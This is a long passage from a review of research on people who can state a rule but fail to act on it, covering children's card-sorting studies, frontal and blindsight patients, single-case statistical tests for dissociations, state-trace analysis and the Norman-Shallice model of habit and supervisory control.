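Two patients cannot show that every case works this way. A scale with intermediate steps might also lead someone to describe a vague hunch as faint vision. Baeyens and two colleagues raised a more basic objection to Shanks and St. John's treatment of learning, arguing that if any successful prediction counts as a sign of awareness, the distinction between aware and unaware knowledge becomes meaningless. Applied to blindsight, this means that a correct guess cannot itself prove that the patient saw something, and her report of the experience must count as evidence. That seems right, but it is also a reason to let her choose from more than two answers.

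### Following a rule or seeing a slot

Blindsight and D.F.'s slot task involve perception, and H.M.'s tracing involves a motor skill. D.F. knew the rule, which was to put the card through the slot, but could not report the angle she needed to follow it. H.M. also had the instructions. These patients show that people can use information they cannot report, but they do not show that people can follow a rule they cannot state.

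The weather task comes closest to involving a rule, but even there, "this card usually means rain" is a tendency that people pick up from experience. With only 14 combinations of cards, a player could also learn what tends to follow each one without forming a general rule. Shanks and St. John thought that people in experiments on hidden rules often remember examples or fragments in a similar way, and so have no rule to report when the examiner asks for one.

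None of the four demonstrations includes the exact reverse of the Moscow case, a patient who correctly tapped twice for each of the examiner's taps but could not state the rule. D.F. posted the plaque but could not match it, which shows that acting is not always harder than reporting. But her case does not rule out that acting was harder than answering for the woman in Moscow, or for the young children who can say where a card goes in a sorting game and then put it somewhere else.

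## Whether the question was as hard as the action

Psychologists call that sorting game the Dimensional Change Card Sort. It resembles the Wisconsin test but is simpler, with two sorting rules instead of three and only one change between them. The examiner also tells the child which rule to use, so failure to discover the rule cannot explain a wrong sort.

Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003), in *Helping children apply their knowledge to their behavior on a dimension-switching task*, describe a typical session. One box displays a red truck and the other a blue star. The child gets cards showing either a blue truck or a red star, so every card matches one box by colour and the other by shape. In the colour game, she has no trouble putting blue trucks in the box with the blue star. The examiner then says that the colour game is over, and that in the shape game trucks go here and stars go there.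 When he asks where the trucks go, she points to the red truck. But when he hands her a blue truck and says "Here's a truck", she puts it with the blue star.

Zelazo, Frye and Rapus described this behaviour in 1996 and called it a dissociation between knowing rules and using them. Three-year-olds sorted by the old rule even after they were asked about the new rules at the start of a trial and pointed to the right boxes.

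Kirkham and colleagues later ran the standard game with 19 three-year-olds and 12 four-year-olds. After the rule changed, 42 per cent of the three-year-olds and 92 per cent of the four-year-olds sorted at least five of six cards by the new rule. Wrong answers about the rules were much rarer than wrong sorts. The whole experiment had 119 children, most of whom played altered versions of the game, and only seven ever got a question about the rules wrong. *Development of reference assignment in children* reports lower rates of switching, with five of 20 three-year-olds and 16 of 24 five-year-olds changing to the new rule. In both studies, more than 80 per cent of children sorted either every card correctly after the change or every card incorrectly, so the errors were not occasional slips.

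### The equal-demand premise

The usual inference from this result has four steps:

1. After the change, the child correctly answers "Where do the trucks go?"
2. A child who answers correctly knows the rule of the shape game.
3. The same child sorts a blue truck by colour.
4. So knowledge of a rule and control of action are separate, and control can fail while knowledge is intact.

The last step also assumes that answering the question and sorting the card require equally strong knowledge of the rule. If the question is easier, the same shaky knowledge could be enough to answer it but not enough to sort the card correctly. In the same way, someone can use the same hearing to understand a friend on the phone at home and still miss half of what she says at a noisy party.

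In an earlier experiment, the question required less than the action did. *Age-related Asynchrony of Knowledge and Action* (1991) reports on 66 children aged 31, 33.5 or 36 months who heard two sorting rules, for instance one for things found inside the house and one for things found outside. In the knowledge task, they only had to say which rule's condition an item met. The two younger groups did better at this than at sorting, while the oldest did equally well at both. But sorting took an extra step, because a child who could say that a bed belongs indoors still had to connect "indoors" with the right place to put it. In a second experiment, with groups of 12, help with remembering the rules did not improve sorting, which makes forgetting a less likely explanation, but sorting still required the extra step.

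In tests of knowledge-action dissociation, a question may be so easy that it makes weak knowledge look sound. Shanks and St. John had the opposite worry about research on learning without awareness, that the questions were too insensitive to detect what people knew.

### Asking where blue trucks go

The question "Where do the trucks go?" does not mention colour, but the card in the child's hand shows a blue truck. Munakata and Yerys (2001) therefore asked three-year-olds questions that named both features, such as "Where do blue trucks go in the shape game?" This is a matched question, a knowledge question containing the same conflicting information as the action it is compared with. The children now made the same mistake in their answers as in their sorting, with no systematic gap between the two. Blackwell, Cepeda and Munakata (2009), in *When simple things are meaningful*, take this as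 evidence against the view that knowledge and action are separate. Kirkham and colleagues, who explain the children's errors differently, also accept the finding.

Children who could say where trucks go answered wrongly when the question mentioned blue trucks, so the finding is more than a failure to detect a gap between knowledge and action.

Morton and Munakata (2002), in *Are you listening?*, found the same thing in a task without boxes or cards. Six-year-olds had to judge whether a speaker was happy or sad. They first went by what the speaker said, and then the experimenters told them to go by the tone of voice, so a sad sentence in a cheerful voice should now have counted as happy. Many children kept judging by the words, although they could answer simple questions about what a happy or sad voice meant in the new game. When the questions mentioned both the words and the tone, they answered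 incorrectly too.

An experiment with a puppet also suggests that the three-year-olds' problem is not just in controlling their own hands. The children judged the puppet's sorting instead of placing cards themselves, so they had no movement to hold back. They still told the puppet it was wrong when it switched correctly to the new rule and right when it kept to the old one.

The child answers the question by pointing to a box and sorts by putting a card in one of the same two boxes. These gestures are similar, so the original gap was not really between saying and doing. The important difference seems to be that the question is about trucks in general, while the card she sorts shows a blue truck.

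So the question and the sorting are not equally demanding in the standard game, and the game is not good evidence that knowledge and control of action are separate. The children's answers to simple questions still differ reliably from their sorting, and that difference needs an explanation.

A question and an action can produce different results even when they are closely matched. One could object that a perfectly matched question just repeats the action, since pointing to the box for a blue truck is very nearly sorting a blue truck, and two measures of the same thing should agree. But D.F. could post a plaque through a slot and could not turn the same plaque to match the same slot. Infants may provide another example. Kirkham and colleagues mention that infants of about eight months, who have just watched someone hide a toy in a new place, occasionally look at that place while reaching for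 the old one. The infants look and reach in the same scene, but this is weak evidence because it happens only occasionally.

### Answers that the boxes give away

Buss and Spencer (2012), in *When seeing is knowing*, question whether a correct answer shows that a child knows the rule. The pictures on the boxes stay in view while the examiner asks where the trucks go. Only one of them shows a truck, so a child could find the answer by looking for a truck, without remembering any rule. The children who failed at sorting did use the pictures this way, and they guessed when the pictures were unavailable. Buss and Spencer therefore suggest that there might be no dissociation in this game.

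Kirkham and colleagues had considered this explanation nine years earlier and had a good reply. When the examiner hands over the card and says "Here's a truck", there is still only one truck on the boxes. A child who can find the match when he asks the question should be able to find it a moment later, so something about the card must be getting in her way. But this reply leaves open whether she knew the rule or could only find the matching truck.

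Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that these children don't know the new rule. When Perner and Lang took the pictures off the boxes and left everything else the same, three-year-olds sorted correctly after the rule changed. Those children must have remembered where things went. This is a guess, but perhaps children learn where things go when they have no pictures to rely on, and don't bother when they do.

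The same problem affects research on adults. The slips of paper used to prevent forgetting in the letter-monitoring task could also have helped people answer when the experimenter asked for the rule again, so their correct answers are less impressive.

### A rule for choosing between rules

Zelazo, Muller and colleagues (2003), in *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood*, argue that the child's correct answers reflect real knowledge. On their theory, she knows the two colour rules and the two shape rules but lacks a higher-order rule that joins them: if this is the colour game, use the colour rules, and if it is the shape game, use the shape rules. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules* explains this in terms of reflection. A three-year-old may form a second rule but does not consider it in relation to the first, while a four-year-old starts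 to form a rule that governs both.

This theory predicts that a matched question will be as hard as sorting the card. Only the shape rules mention trucks, so the child can answer "Where do the trucks go?" without choosing between the two pairs of rules. A question about "blue trucks" involves both pairs, which point to different boxes, and she has no rule for choosing between them. Zelazo and colleagues can therefore accept the matched-question result and still say that she knows the shape rules but not when they apply.

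Their nine experiments give this some support. Most of the three- and four-year-olds failed the standard game, but they usually did well with four rules that did not conflict, so the number of rules was not the main problem. Further experiments suggested that particular old rules, such as "if red, then there", stayed active after the change. Choosing one pair of rules also seemed to suppress the rejected pair, which would make that pair harder to use later.

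The main difficulty for the theory comes from games that have the same structure but involve only one feature. Brooks and colleagues had three-year-olds put aeroplanes with an aeroplane and dogs with a dog, then swap the places in a "silly" game. These were also two games with two rules each, so a child without a higher-order rule should have failed. Kirkham and colleagues report that 99 per cent succeeded. Zelazo and colleagues also found that the effect of conflict depended on whether the rules involved one feature or two, and revised their theory to specify more precisely when children should have trouble. The revised theory fits the results better, but it no longer explains them by the number of levels in a set of rules alone.

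### Attention that stays on the old feature

Kirkham and colleagues think the child has the new rules ready until she sees the card. She has been thinking of these cards as blue things and red things, and when a blue truck appears, her attention goes back to its colour. They call this attentional inertia. It explains why the silly game is easy, since throughout that game she attends to what kind of thing the picture shows.

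Matched questions should be hard on this account too, because the word "blue" draws attention to the old feature just as the card does. But if the word distracts the child, those who think children know the rule have good grounds to reply that a wrong answer to a matched question does not show that she didn't know it. The simple question would then be the better test of knowledge, and the matched question would test whether she can use what she knows despite a distraction. Making two measures equally hard does not guarantee that either measures knowledge alone.

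To test their account, Kirkham and colleagues changed how strongly the game drew attention to each feature. In one version, the examiner asked "What's this one?" before each sort, and the child had to name the relevant feature. In this version 78 per cent of three-year-olds switched, significantly more than the 42 per cent in the standard game. In another version, the sorted cards lay face up, so that blue trucks remained visible under the blue star. The proportion of four-year-olds who switched fell from 92 to 57 per cent, a difference that only just reached statistical significance with 26 children. Hiding the card in an envelope before the child sorted it did not make a significant difference. This result is a slight problem for their account, although the child then also had to remember what was on the card.

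The effect of naming is the most useful of these results. The card and the rules were unchanged, yet saying "truck" was often enough to get the child to use the rules. For the woman in Moscow, practice in saying the right words had not led to the right movements. But this result does not settle the dispute over the children, because naming may have strengthened the rule as well as redirecting attention. Also, in Zelazo and colleagues' theory, children form rules by talking to themselves, perhaps silently, and naming may have helped them do so.

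Evidence from adults favours attention over a missing rule as the explanation for the children's failure. Adults slow down when they switch between sorting by colour and by shape, even in a computer version of this game, although they can understand a rule about which game they are playing. A missing rule could still contribute, because three-year-olds fail to switch rather than just slowing down.

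Kirkham and colleagues also predict that a child holding a card showing a blue truck would still correctly answer "Where do the trucks go?" This is worth testing, because if the sight of the card captures her attention, it might spoil her answer too.

### Correct answers that came more slowly

Blackwell and colleagues looked for differences in knowledge among children who could all answer simple questions. They proposed that children can hold a rule in mind more or less strongly, and that a weakly held rule is enough to answer an easy question but not to overcome a competing response. On this view, children who switch rules should answer even simple questions faster than children who perseverate.

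Researchers tested 42 children aged five or six on a harder computer game with three features. Thirty perseverated and 12 switched. The switchers took an average of 1,229 milliseconds to answer simple questions about the rules, compared with 1,678 for the perseverators. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age and for general speed, which they measured with two easy tasks.

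The pictures in this game still varied in shape, colour and size, so the switchers might have been faster because they were better at ignoring irrelevant features. The children therefore also played a game with only stripes and dots, which had nothing to ignore and only one pair of rules. The switchers were again faster. They were no quicker at learning which of two rocks an animal usually hid behind, so they do not seem to have been faster simply because they were brighter or more motivated.

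This is a problem for both of the other accounts if they assume that children who switch and children who perseverate know the current rule equally well. The evidence is modest, since there were only 12 switchers and response speed is an indirect measure of how strongly someone holds a rule. Blackwell and colleagues accept that difficulty in suppressing old information may also contribute to perseveration. Still, the result shows that two children can both answer a question correctly and differ in a way that predicts what they will do, a difference an examiner will miss by recording only whether answers are right or wrong.

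### Which patients answered a matched question

This evidence doesn't settle whether the same is true of adults with brain damage. Kirkham and colleagues note that patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex, like three-year-olds, have trouble switching tasks when the stimulus is relevant to both. The resemblance makes it more likely that simple questions also overstate what patients know. But an immature brain and a damaged one may produce the same errors for different reasons, so one has to look at what examiners asked in each case.

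| Test | How examiners learned what the person knew | Did this involve the same information as the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping, Moscow | Asked for the instruction | No, she had no new tap to answer |
| Left and right hands, Moscow | Had her say "left" or "right" at each command | Nearly, though she had practised the words |
| Card sorting, Teuber's patients | Heard remarks about the card in hand | Yes, though the remarks were spontaneous |
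| Card sorting after disclosure, Stuss and colleagues | Told patients the possible principles | No, they did not ask where each card belonged |
| Letter monitoring | Asked what plus and minus meant | No, the letters had stopped |
| Shopping errands | Considered patients' memory in general | No, this did not test each rule when it applied |
| EVR's social judgement | Described situations to him | No, he did not have to live with the outcome |
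| Gambling task | Asked what was going on in the game | Only partly, since no immediate $100 was at stake |
| Reversed patterns | Heard that the rule had changed | No, this did not show which pattern they would pick |
| Lifting a tray | Asked about the paralysed arm | No, the question did not concern the tray |
| Blindsight with commentary keys | Asked whether the patient had seen the stimulus | Yes, it was the one she had just guessed about |
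| D.F.'s slot | Had her turn the plaque to match it | Yes, with the same plaque and slot |

The criticism applies most clearly to goal neglect and to EVR. Someone who can say that a plus means "watch the right" has answered without reading letters at the same time. An examiner could make the question harder by stopping the display just after the sign, showing the next pair of letters and asking which one to read. If people who ignore the sign also choose the wrong letter, they resemble the three-year-olds. If they choose correctly and then go back to ignoring the sign, the gap is real even with a matched question, although stopping the display would also remove the time pressure. A matched question for EVR is much harder to design, because it would have to be about a decision he was facing that day, with his own money or job at stake.

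The evidence from Moscow is mixed. When the woman tapped once and the examiner asked whether that was right, she said yes. To answer correctly, she had to apply the rule to a particular tap, much as the children did when they corrected the puppet, and she failed. This suggests she understood the rule less well than her recitation implied. But in the two-handed task, her words were mostly right and her movements mostly wrong. This is the better comparison because she spoke and moved in response to the same commands, although she had practised the words separately.

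Teuber's patients are the hardest to explain with this criticism. The card they were holding contained all the conflicting information when they correctly said its placement was wrong, and they still misplaced it. Weak knowledge could still be part of the explanation if placing a card requires knowing the rule better than commenting on the card does. But an easier question cannot be the reason, because they were commenting on the same card they misplaced. Teuber described this behaviour without counting it, so it is not known how many patients did this or how often.

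## How large a gap must be to count as a dissociation

Teuber's patients announced their own errors, which made the gap between knowledge and action obvious. With most patients, an examiner has only a knowledge score and an action score, and must decide whether they differ by more than chance and ordinary variation would produce. Researchers often have to decide this one patient at a time, because brain injuries differ and an average over several patients can hide each patient's pattern.

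### Passing one test and failing the other

Conventionally, a patient showed a dissociation if he was impaired on one task and within normal limits on another. If impairment means scoring in the lowest 5 per cent of healthy people, a patient at the 6th percentile on the knowledge test and the 4th on the action test shows a dissociation, although he did almost equally badly on both. If his true level on both tests is exactly at the cut-off, and chance is equally likely to raise or lower each score independently, then half of the time he will pass one test and fail the other.

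Healthy people can also score low on one test but not on another. If two tests are unrelated, 9.5 per cent of healthy people will fall in the lowest 5 per cent on exactly one of them. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* reports computer simulations in which simulated healthy people often met the conventional rule for a dissociation.

A better rule has to compare the two scores with each other as well as with a cut-off.

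### Comparing one patient with a small control group

The usual test for a single score comes from biology, where Sokal and Rohlf proposed it in 1981. John Crawford and David Howell popularized it in neuropsychology in 1998. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, describe it as an ordinary comparison of two groups in which one group has a single member. If the patient scores x, and n controls have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, then

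t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

The examiner looks this number up in the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The t distribution has thicker tails than the normal curve, which allow for a small group giving only a rough estimate of how much healthy people vary. The resulting probability is also an estimate of the proportion of healthy people who would score lower than the patient.

Researchers used to skip this allowance and treat the controls' mean and standard deviation as exact. With five controls, a patient 1.7 standard deviations below the mean would seem to be in the lowest 4.5 per cent. The Crawford and Howell test puts him in roughly the lowest 10 per cent, which is not enough to call him impaired.

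Two tests usually have different scales, so the examiner first expresses each score as the number of control standard deviations above or below the controls' mean, then subtracts one from the other to get a gap, D. How unusual that gap is depends on the correlation, r, between the two tests in the controls. If healthy people who do well on one test nearly always do well on the other, even a modest gap is rare.

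The Revised Standardized Difference Test, which Crawford and Paul Garthwaite presented in 2005, takes account of this:

- a = (1 + r)(1 − r²)
- b = (1 − r)[4(n − 1)² + 4(1 + r)(n − 1) + (1 + r)(5 + r)]
- d = −2D² × n(n − 1)² / (n + 1)
- t = √[(−b + √(b² − 4ad)) / 2a]

This t also has n − 1 degrees of freedom. The formula is complicated because both standard deviations are estimates, so the difference between two scores standardized with them does not follow the t distribution exactly. The result is always positive, so the examiner has to look at the scores to see which is worse.

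Crawford and Garthwaite combined the two tests into criteria for two kinds of dissociation. Both kinds require a significant gap between the patient's scores on the two tasks. In a classical dissociation, the patient also scores significantly below the controls on only one task, and in a strong dissociation, on both. The tests for a deficit are one-tailed, so only low scores count, while the test of the gap is two-tailed, so a gap in either direction counts. All the tests use the 5 per cent level. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray had already proposed operational criteria in *Wanted* (2003), but the 2005 version has a more accurate test of the gap.

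### A worked example

Suppose 20 controls take a knowledge test and an action test. They average 18 on knowledge, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 40 on action, with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between the tests is 0.5. A patient scores 17 on knowledge and 22 on action.

The patient is 0.67 standard deviations below the mean on knowledge and 3.6 below it on action. Dividing each score by √(21/20), or about 1.025, gives t values of −0.65 and −3.51. The gap between the two scores, D, is 2.93 standard deviations. In the formula for the gap's t value, a is 1.125, b is 783.125 and d is about −5,917, which gives a t of 2.73.

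With 19 degrees of freedom, a deficit is significant if t is below −1.73, and a gap is significant if t is above 2.09. The table adds two more invented patients, compared with the same controls.

| Knowledge and action scores | t for knowledge | t for action | t for the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 and 22 | −0.65 | −3.51 | 2.73 | Classical dissociation |
| 16 and 31 | −1.30 | −1.76 | 0.44 | No dissociation |
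| 15 and 17 | −1.95 | −4.49 | 2.43 | Strong dissociation |

The patient with 16 and 31 passes one test and fails the other, so the conventional rule would have counted him as showing a dissociation. But his gap is less than half a standard deviation, and many healthy people have a larger one.

An estimated 26 per cent of healthy people would score lower than the original patient on knowledge, and about 0.1 per cent would score lower on action. An estimated 1.3 per cent would have a gap at least as large in either direction. It is reasonable to conclude that his action is impaired and that the gap is unusual.

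A non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a deficit, so his knowledge may still be impaired. Rittmo and McIntosh stress that single-case tests have little power to detect deficits. Suppose an injury lowers people's scores by two standard deviations on average and leaves their spread unchanged. With 20 controls, the test would detect the deficit in only about 59 per cent of injured people. Testing thousands of controls would raise this only to about 64 per cent, because each patient would still provide just one score.

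The result also depends on the correlation between the two tests. If they had been uncorrelated in the controls, the same scores would have given a t of 1.97 for the gap, and the patient would not have met the criteria. An examiner can make only a rough estimate of the correlation from 20 people.

Claims of a strong dissociation need extra caution because, according to Rittmo and McIntosh, the difference test gives false positives too often for patients who are equally and severely impaired on both tasks. The problem begins when both scores are more than two standard deviations from the mean. At eight standard deviations, the false-positive rate is nearly 35 per cent instead of 5. Crawford and Garthwaite later developed Bayesian versions of these tests, which simulate many plausible values for the controls' true mean and spread and calculate how unusual the patient would be under each. These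 versions give a range as well as a single estimate, and one can also adjust for differences such as age.

All these tests measure whether a gap is unusual, not whether it exists. About one in six healthy adults ignored the sign throughout the letter-monitoring task but could still state the rule. A patient who did the same would show a knowledge-action dissociation, but this would be poor evidence that his injury caused it. To attribute the gap to the injury, an examiner needs suitable controls, and it is not obvious what those would be for a language model.

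### When every control gets the answer right

Most questions about rules in this literature were easy, which can produce a ceiling effect, where scores cluster at the top of the scale. If all 20 controls recall the rule perfectly, their standard deviation is zero, and the Crawford and Howell formula requires dividing by zero. The correlation between knowledge and action is also undefined, so the difference test cannot be computed either.

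Nearly perfect control scores are more dangerous than perfect ones, because the formula then gives a result, which can be misleading. Suppose that 19 controls score ten out of ten and one scores nine. The mean is 9.95 and the standard deviation is 0.22. A patient who scores nine gets a t of −4.15, apparently a very severe deficit, although one of the 20 controls got the same score. The test assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but these are bunched at the maximum.

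A ceiling also hides differences in knowledge. Someone who barely remembers a rule and someone who knows it thoroughly will both score ten out of ten, so an error caused by weak knowledge can look like a failure to use knowledge. This may have happened with the three-year-olds.

One remedy is to make the questions harder until healthy people make some mistakes. The examiner could ask about the rule after a delay, ask about exceptions, or use matched questions. But a patient who knows the rule may still fail these harder questions.

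Confidence ratings could also spread out the scores, because two people who give the same correct answer may differ in how sure they are. But these ratings depend on insight, which brain damage often impairs. The woman in Moscow, for example, was ready to say that a wrong tap was right.

Response times may be the most useful measure when everyone answers correctly. Blackwell and colleagues used them to find a difference between children who could all answer the questions. But brain damage slows many people on almost everything, so an examiner would also have to measure the patient's speed on easy tasks. Response times also tend to have a long tail of slow answers, so researchers often take logarithms to bring them closer to a bell curve.

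If none of this is practical, the examiner can compare the patient's action score only with the scores of controls who, like him, recalled the rule perfectly. A low score then shows that he followed the rule less well than other people who could state it. This is a weaker claim than that his standardized scores differ, but the examiner can test it with the data at hand.

### Unreliable measures

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. Asking three questions about a rule will usually give a less reliable score than observing a hundred responses, and this difference in reliability alone can produce a misleading gap.

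Suppose a patient's knowledge and control of action have both fallen by three standard deviations, as measured without error. Measurement error spreads out the controls' scores, so the same loss amounts to fewer standard deviations on a noisy test. If the action test has a reliability of 0.9, he should score about 2.8 standard deviations below average on it. On a knowledge test with a reliability of 0.3, he should score only 1.6 below. With 20 controls, he would typically fail the action test and pass the knowledge test, despite equal losses in both abilities. The difference test would probably not find this gap significant, but the gap grows in proportion to the loss, so a patient with larger but equal losses could meet the criteria for a strong dissociation.

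Noise can hide a real gap too. When two tests are equally spread out, the reliability of the difference between them is

(average reliability of the tests − r) / (1 − r)

If both tests have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.5, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.4. Measurement error then accounts for 60% of the variation in healthy people's gaps, which makes a patient's real gap harder to detect. Running more trials or testing the patient twice would help, but repeating a test is awkward in this field because people who have been asked about a rule sometimes start to follow it.

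### From two patients to two systems

A significant gap in one patient may only mean that the action task is harder, so the argument for separate systems needs a double dissociation. Davies's *Double Dissociation* gives an example from memory. H.M. could repeat six digits in order but could not form lasting memories of new events. Another patient, K.F., could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. K.F.'s case forced a change in the leading theory, which held that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested that K.F. had this pattern, Tim Shallice told her it was theoretically impossible.

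The argument from such a pair of patients to separate systems runs roughly as follows:

1. Patient A does normally on Task I and badly on Task II, and patient B does the reverse.
2. The healthy mind is made of partly separate components.
3. The two patients had the same components before their injuries.
4. Brain damage can weaken or remove components but cannot add new ones.
5. The best explanation of the two patterns is that the patients have damage to different components.
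6. So the two tasks depend, at least in part, on different components.

The second, third and fourth premises are working assumptions of the field. The fourth is consistent with patients finding ways round their difficulties, because they can do so by using intact abilities in a new way, as the shop director did when he recited his list. The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. Davies argues that this premise is an ordinary scientific judgement about which explanation is best, and that a double dissociation does not logically entail separate components.

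A patient who can read common words but not rare ones may not have lost a special system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read. Shallice called this kind of result a resource artefact and identified it as an explanation that researchers have to rule out. A double dissociation is supposed to do this, but a loosely defined one does not. Suppose a single system performs both tasks. Performance on Task I holds up under moderate damage and then drops sharply, while performance on Task II declines steadily. Two patients with different amounts of damage might then score as follows.

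| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, 30 per cent of the system damaged | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B, 60 per cent of the system damaged | 10 | 40 |

Patient A can be better at Task I than Task II, and patient B better at Task II than Task I, even when both have damage to the same system and B just has more of it. The sign of this is that A does better than B on both tasks. Shallice therefore required that A do better than B on Task I and B do better than A on Task II. More damage to one system cannot produce that pattern, provided that damage never improves performance.

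The average scores of Milner's surgical groups do cross over, since the frontal group was worse at word fluency and better at recall. D.F. and the woman with optic ataxia also cross over, since D.F. was better at grasping objects and the other woman was better at telling them apart. The evidence is much weaker for stating a rule and following it. Nobody described so far showed the reverse of the Moscow woman's pattern on the same test, so the argument for separate systems lacks its first premise.

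Even a crossover leaves other explanations open. Both tasks might use the same two components, with Task I relying more on one and Task II more on the other. Or there may be no distinct components at all. Davies repeats Shallice's example of two people with blind spots in different places. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and the other shows the reverse, but nobody would conclude that the brain has separate systems for seeing at 9 and 15 degrees. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a test in which researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system. They concluded that double dissociations in a system made of modules will not typically reveal what the modules are.

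### Dunn and Kirsner's objection

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued more generally that a single process can produce the pattern of even a double dissociation if it improves one score and worsens the other. For example, a cautious person makes fewer errors but finishes fewer items in the time allowed. If patient A is more cautious than patient B, then A does better on accuracy and B does better on speed, so their scores cross over even though they differ only in caution.

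They proposed looking for a reversed association, in which two scores rise together in one comparison between groups or conditions, but one rises while the other falls in another comparison. Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence* why a single process cannot produce both patterns. If each score always moves in one direction as the process strengthens, the two scores must either always move together or always move in opposite directions.

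This objection matters less when researchers know which way each score should move. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* argues that Dunn and Kirsner's extra requirement is needed only when that direction is uncertain. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof for cases where the direction is known. If a stronger process can never lower either score, a rise in one score means the process got stronger, and a fall in the other means it got weaker. A single process cannot do both at once, so a crossover is enough to reject the single-process account.

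Most tests of knowledge and action should fall under this simpler case, because knowing a rule better should help people follow it. But some of the frontal patients tested by Stuss and colleagues seemed to lapse more often once they knew the sorting principles. That finding was tentative, but it is a reason to check whether knowledge helps or hinders performance before relying on a crossover.

Ruling out a single process also does not establish that there are two independent ones. Kadlec and van Rooij constructed a counterexample with two processes, one of which weakens as the other strengthens. A task that depends on their sum can improve at first and then get worse, which is enough to create a reversed association. Yet the two processes are completely tied together, so damage could not affect one and spare the other.

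### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, applies this reasoning to many groups or conditions at once. The researcher plots one score against the other, with one point for each group in each condition. If only one underlying variable changes, and neither score falls as it increases, the points must lie on a single curve that never turns downwards. The curve can otherwise have any shape, so it doesn't matter if one test is harder or more sensitive than the other.

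Suppose patients and controls learn two, four or six rules, then answer questions about the rules and try to follow them. The invented results below are ordered by knowledge score, with two possible sets of action scores.

| Group and number of rules | Knowledge (% correct) | Action, case 1 (% correct) | Action, case 2 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, two | 98 | 95 | 95 |
| Patients, two | 94 | 85 | 60 |
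| Controls, four | 92 | 80 | 80 |
| Patients, four | 86 | 65 | 40 |
| Controls, six | 84 | 60 | 60 |
| Patients, six | 75 | 35 | 20 |

In case 1, a conventional analysis would probably find a dissociation. With six rules, the patients score nine points lower than the controls on knowledge and 25 points lower on action. But when the two groups' scores are plotted together, lower knowledge always goes with lower action, so all six points fit one rising curve. The patients might have learned every rule less well, with action suffering more because it needs stronger knowledge. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that many well-known dissociations have disappeared in this way, because they depended on assuming a straight-line relation between ability and score.

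In case 2, patients who learned two rules score two points higher on knowledge than controls who learned four, but follow the rules far less well. No single curve in which rule-following rises with knowledge can fit both groups, so they must differ in something other than the strength of their knowledge. With real data, one would first have to show that the two-point difference was not due to chance.

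The method works only if the groups' knowledge scores overlap. If every patient had known less than every control, a single curve could have fitted almost any set of lower action scores from the patients. Ceiling effects also undermine the method, because when everyone has a perfect knowledge score, the points all lie on one vertical line and cannot be used to rule out a single explanation for both groups.

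Researchers disagree about how much the shape of the curve matters. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* gives the usual interpretation, that a curve which changes direction indicates at least two underlying variables unless the assumption about direction was wrong. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, think the method does not need that assumption. They show that a model of how people categorize objects can produce a curve that changes direction when only one quantity in the model varies. In their view, any unbroken curve is consistent with a single varying quantity, but points scattered over an area are not.

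They also warn against using the method to count mental systems. A plot that can only be explained by two varying quantities might come from two systems or from one system with two adjustable properties. In case 2, the plot would look the same whether the patients had an intact store of rules and a damaged control system or a single system in which old habits had grown stronger relative to new rules. They add that a single rising curve rules out a double dissociation but is not evidence for or against a single one.

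## Models of how a stated rule can fail to control action

Test scores alone cannot show whether a patient has lost some means of enforcing a rule or holds the rule too weakly to override a habit. Researchers have built models of both ideas, which specify what happens between a signal and a response and what goes wrong after damage. Three of these models can account for a person who states a rule and breaks it.

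### Habits and a supervisory system

People do many familiar things without paying attention to them. Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, explain this by supposing that each well-learned action has a schema, a stored pattern that can run the action without supervision. The schema for driving activates smaller schemas for steering, braking and overtaking, and the braking schema then runs when something like a red light triggers it.

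Several schemas are usually active at once. The model selects among them like this:

1. Each schema gains activation from anything in the situation that matches its trigger conditions.
2. Schemas that need the same hand, or the same part of memory, inhibit one another, which magnifies small differences between them.
3. A schema takes control once its activation passes a threshold.
4. If habit would give the wrong act, a supervisory system raises the activation of the right schema or lowers that of the wrong one.

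The supervisory system biases the competition but never selects an action directly, so a strong enough trigger can win even when a healthy person is trying to attend to something else. People need the system for planning, correcting mistakes, doing something new or dangerous, and resisting a habit or temptation. Its influence fades when attention lapses. For example, one of the two men had decided not to take another bite of a rich cake, but ate it when he stopped attending for a moment.

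Norman and Shallice noticed that losing a single mechanism, the supervisory system, would produce two seemingly contradictory problems that clinicians see in frontal patients. If brain damage removes this system but leaves the schemas intact, nothing can stop a schema that is much more active than the rest, and the patient perseverates. When several schemas are about equally active, small changes in the surroundings determine which one controls action, so the patient is easily distracted.

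Some evidence counts against a single cause. *Executive Functions in Aging* compared 25 young adults with 25 people over 60 on a version of the card-sorting test. The older group more often stopped sorting by a principle that was still correct, but did not perseverate more. The paper attributes losing the principle to interference, and perseveration to a failure to switch after negative feedback. However, healthy ageing is a poor substitute for frontal damage, so this is only a modest problem for the model.

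The model can explain how a patient could state a rule but fail to follow it. According to Norman and Shallice, a willed act needs both strong activation from the supervisory system and a "mandated decision", meaning conscious knowledge that one is to reach a certain end. A patient could keep this knowledge but lack the activation. In the Moscow case, hearing a tap would strongly activate copying, and the patient's knowledge of the rule would not be enough to stop it. A drawing of a cross would not strongly activate any schema, which may be why she did nothing when she saw one.

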